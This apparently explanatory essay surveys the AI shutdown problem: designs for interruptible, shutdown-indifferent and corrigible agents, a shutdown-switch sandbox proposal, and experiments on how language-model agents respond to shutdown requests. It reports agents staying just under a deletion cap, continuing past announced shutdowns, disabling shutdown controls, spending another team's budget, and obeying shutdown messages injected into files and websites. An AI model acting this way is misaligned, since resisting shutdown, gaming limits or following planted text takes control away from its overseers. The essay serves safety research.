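An agent that stays within a limit may be doing exactly what the designer wanted. If the harm begins at the limit, as it does when a rocket nears a populated coast, the machine's reason for staying within it doesn't matter. Staying within the limit becomes a problem when the limit is only a rough sign of harm. Under a cap of 100 deletions a minute, an agent that makes 99 a minute can delete 142,560 files in a day without triggering a shutdown.

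Hurrying before a shutdown resembles the magnet effect in stock markets. It leaves the stop intact, so the harm ends when the term does. The last three responses are worse because they can keep the stop from working. The people who attacked the safety controllers in Saudi Arabia allegedly wanted the plant to look normal while it ran unsafely, which is similar to sending a false approval signal.

An agent can respond in any of these ways without aiming to avoid shutdown. In July, the OpenAI agents took more risks as their budgets ran down, and one passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget. Both actions helped with the agents' task.

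People can also make a system hard to stop, even if the system does nothing to resist. Engineers routinely remove single points of failure so that a service keeps running when someone unplugs one machine. Companies benefit when customers can't do without their product. According to the essay, the earliest resistance to unplugging AI is likely to come from such dependence, including the emotional attachment of people who treat an AI system as a friend or partner.

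### Designs that try to remove the incentive

Researchers have also tried to build agents that gain nothing from avoiding a stop. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed safe interruptibility for agents that learn by trial and error. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for using the main corridor and 8 for using a back corridor. A guard stops it on half of its trips through the main corridor, and a stopped trip earns nothing, so the main corridor averages 5 points per trip. An ordinary learner will switch to the back corridor, where there is no guard.

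*Enter the Matrix* (2017) explains that Orseau and Armstrong changed Q-learning, a common learning method, so that rewards received after an interruption don't affect how the agent values its earlier actions. The robot then keeps valuing the main corridor at 10. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the aim as an agent that eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. The main objection is that this only controls what an agent learns from being stopped. A language model can foresee a shutdown by reasoning about its off switch, even if nobody has ever used it.

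The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. Such an agent would prefer some ways of spending an hour to others, but wouldn't prefer running for a day to running for an hour, so it would gain nothing by delaying its shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in which agents collected coins in small grid worlds. The agents learned to choose between run lengths almost at random and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

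Thorstad objects that this indifference makes agents less useful. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one yields 9, an ordinary agent chooses the long run, while Thornley's agent chooses each half the time and averages 5. The loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. This is a serious drawback for an agent that has to decide how long to keep working, but it matters less if the overseer sets the length of the run.

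Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks five goals: defer to the person, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. The agent adds up its scores on all five, weighted so that higher goals dominate. If the task score always stays between −20 and +20, weights of 83, 43, 42, 41 and 1 can satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Acting without approval drops the score on the first goal from +1 to −1, which lowers the weighted total by 166 points. The task can raise the total by at most 40, so the agent defers even if it is certain that the person is wrong.

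Nayebi extends the proof to tasks with many steps, but only under very restrictive conditions. The proof multiplies the value of a reward by a factor γ for each step of delay. It requires every safety margin to exceed 2γ ÷ (1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the task's weight counted at its maximum value. The smallest margin is less than a quarter of that sum, so γ must be below 1/9. The proof therefore covers only agents that value a reward one step away at less than a ninth of the same reward now, which excludes an agent that plans thousands of steps ahead. Its upper bound on the chance of a violation also grows at least ninefold with each extra step.

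Nayebi studies how to check an agent that someone may have altered, and proves that no procedure can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. An efficient check is possible over a fixed number of steps. A permission could expire when the checked steps run out, but an agent taking 2 actions a second would use up 1,000 steps in about eight minutes. The check also needs an accurate description of everything the agent will interact with, and nobody has one for the internet.

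*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers giving an AI system the main goal of being shut down, with useful work as its second choice. The system runs inside a fairly weak sandbox, with an off switch just outside it and a much stronger sandbox around both. If the system becomes capable enough to escape the inner sandbox, it presses the switch. Until then, the best it can do is work. The switch could, for example, be a website that shuts the system down on the first visit, so that if the system gained unrestricted internet access, it would use that access to shut itself down.

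Conitzer shows that this would prevent dangerous systems under four assumptions:

- Every dangerous ability comes after some lesser ability that is enough to reach the switch.
- Developers test a system at that intermediate level before building a stronger one.
- The system presses the switch immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

The fourth assumption may be the hardest to meet, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off has a strong reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and keep the product running. Conitzer also worries that the system might waste effort trying to escape, or escape only after people have come to depend on it. A system that can't reach the switch might cause harm so that people will shut it down. Soares and colleagues warned of this risk if the shutdown reward is set too high.

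### How current models respond to a shutdown request

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the newest and largest tests, with 63,000 trials in which a shutdown request reached one of seven models partway through a software task. The models failed to comply in between 0% and 11.7% of cases, depending on the model and the type of task.

Researchers disagree about what such results mean. In an earlier experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, three leading models kept working past an announced shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Thorstad replies that the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that stopping mattered. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by telling them how to let the shutdown happen. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) also think ambiguous instructions confounded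 the earlier results. In 86 of the 1,680 runs (5.1%) in their own, more realistic tests, agents took shortcuts such as disabling shutdown controls or using another team's budget. When the permitted route was blocked, the rate was 15.7 percentage points higher than in the baseline.

Ambiguity doesn't explain every failure to shut down. When Biyani and colleagues let models check a signature on each shutdown request, some confirmed that the request was genuine but carried on, often to finish their work. This is weak evidence of how a system with a hidden goal of its own would behave. The tests also measured only how a model responds to a request, so a model that persuaded its overseer never to send one would score perfectly.

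### Stops that rely on the agent's response

Stopping an agent by sending it a message has another weakness, because anyone may be able to send one. Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files and data that agents read during their tasks, and gave the agents no way to check signatures. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests. Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none, but without signatures it also ignored 47.5% of genuine requests on one set of tasks.

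In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested whether a website could stop a harmful agent by displaying a message. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, has 550 harmful prompts covering eight kinds of misuse, such as collecting personal data and scanning websites for weaknesses. The message appears on the second page the agent visits, so every agent that hasn't already refused the task sees it. Lee and colleagues count a test as a success if the agent then stops before doing anything harmful. They also ran 250 harmless tasks on one model, GPT-5.2, which completed 78.7% of them without the message.

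| Message | Harmful agents stopped, on average | Harmless tasks still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Text developed by automated search to make the task seem illegitimate | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten command to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Text optimised against a different, smaller model | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The best single result was 98%, for the automatically developed message against agents that used Grok-4.3 and could see images. Even at that rate, about 24 of 1,200 agents would continue, and at the average rate about 635 would.

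Telling agents in advance to ignore such messages made them much harder to stop. This foresight came from a person, who wrote it into the agents' instructions. The handwritten command's success rate fell from 62.9% to 7.7%, and the automatically developed message's fell from 56.8% to 16.4%. The legal warning stopped almost none of the agents based on a model whose safety training had been removed.

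Lee and colleagues ran each test only once, on models that have since been replaced, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. The messages that stopped harmful agents most often also stopped most of the harmless ones. A site could stop fewer harmless agents by placing the message only where an agent can do serious damage, such as on payment pages and bulk downloads. But some agents would never visit those pages, or would read them in a form that left the message out, so the real success rates would probably be lower than in the tests.
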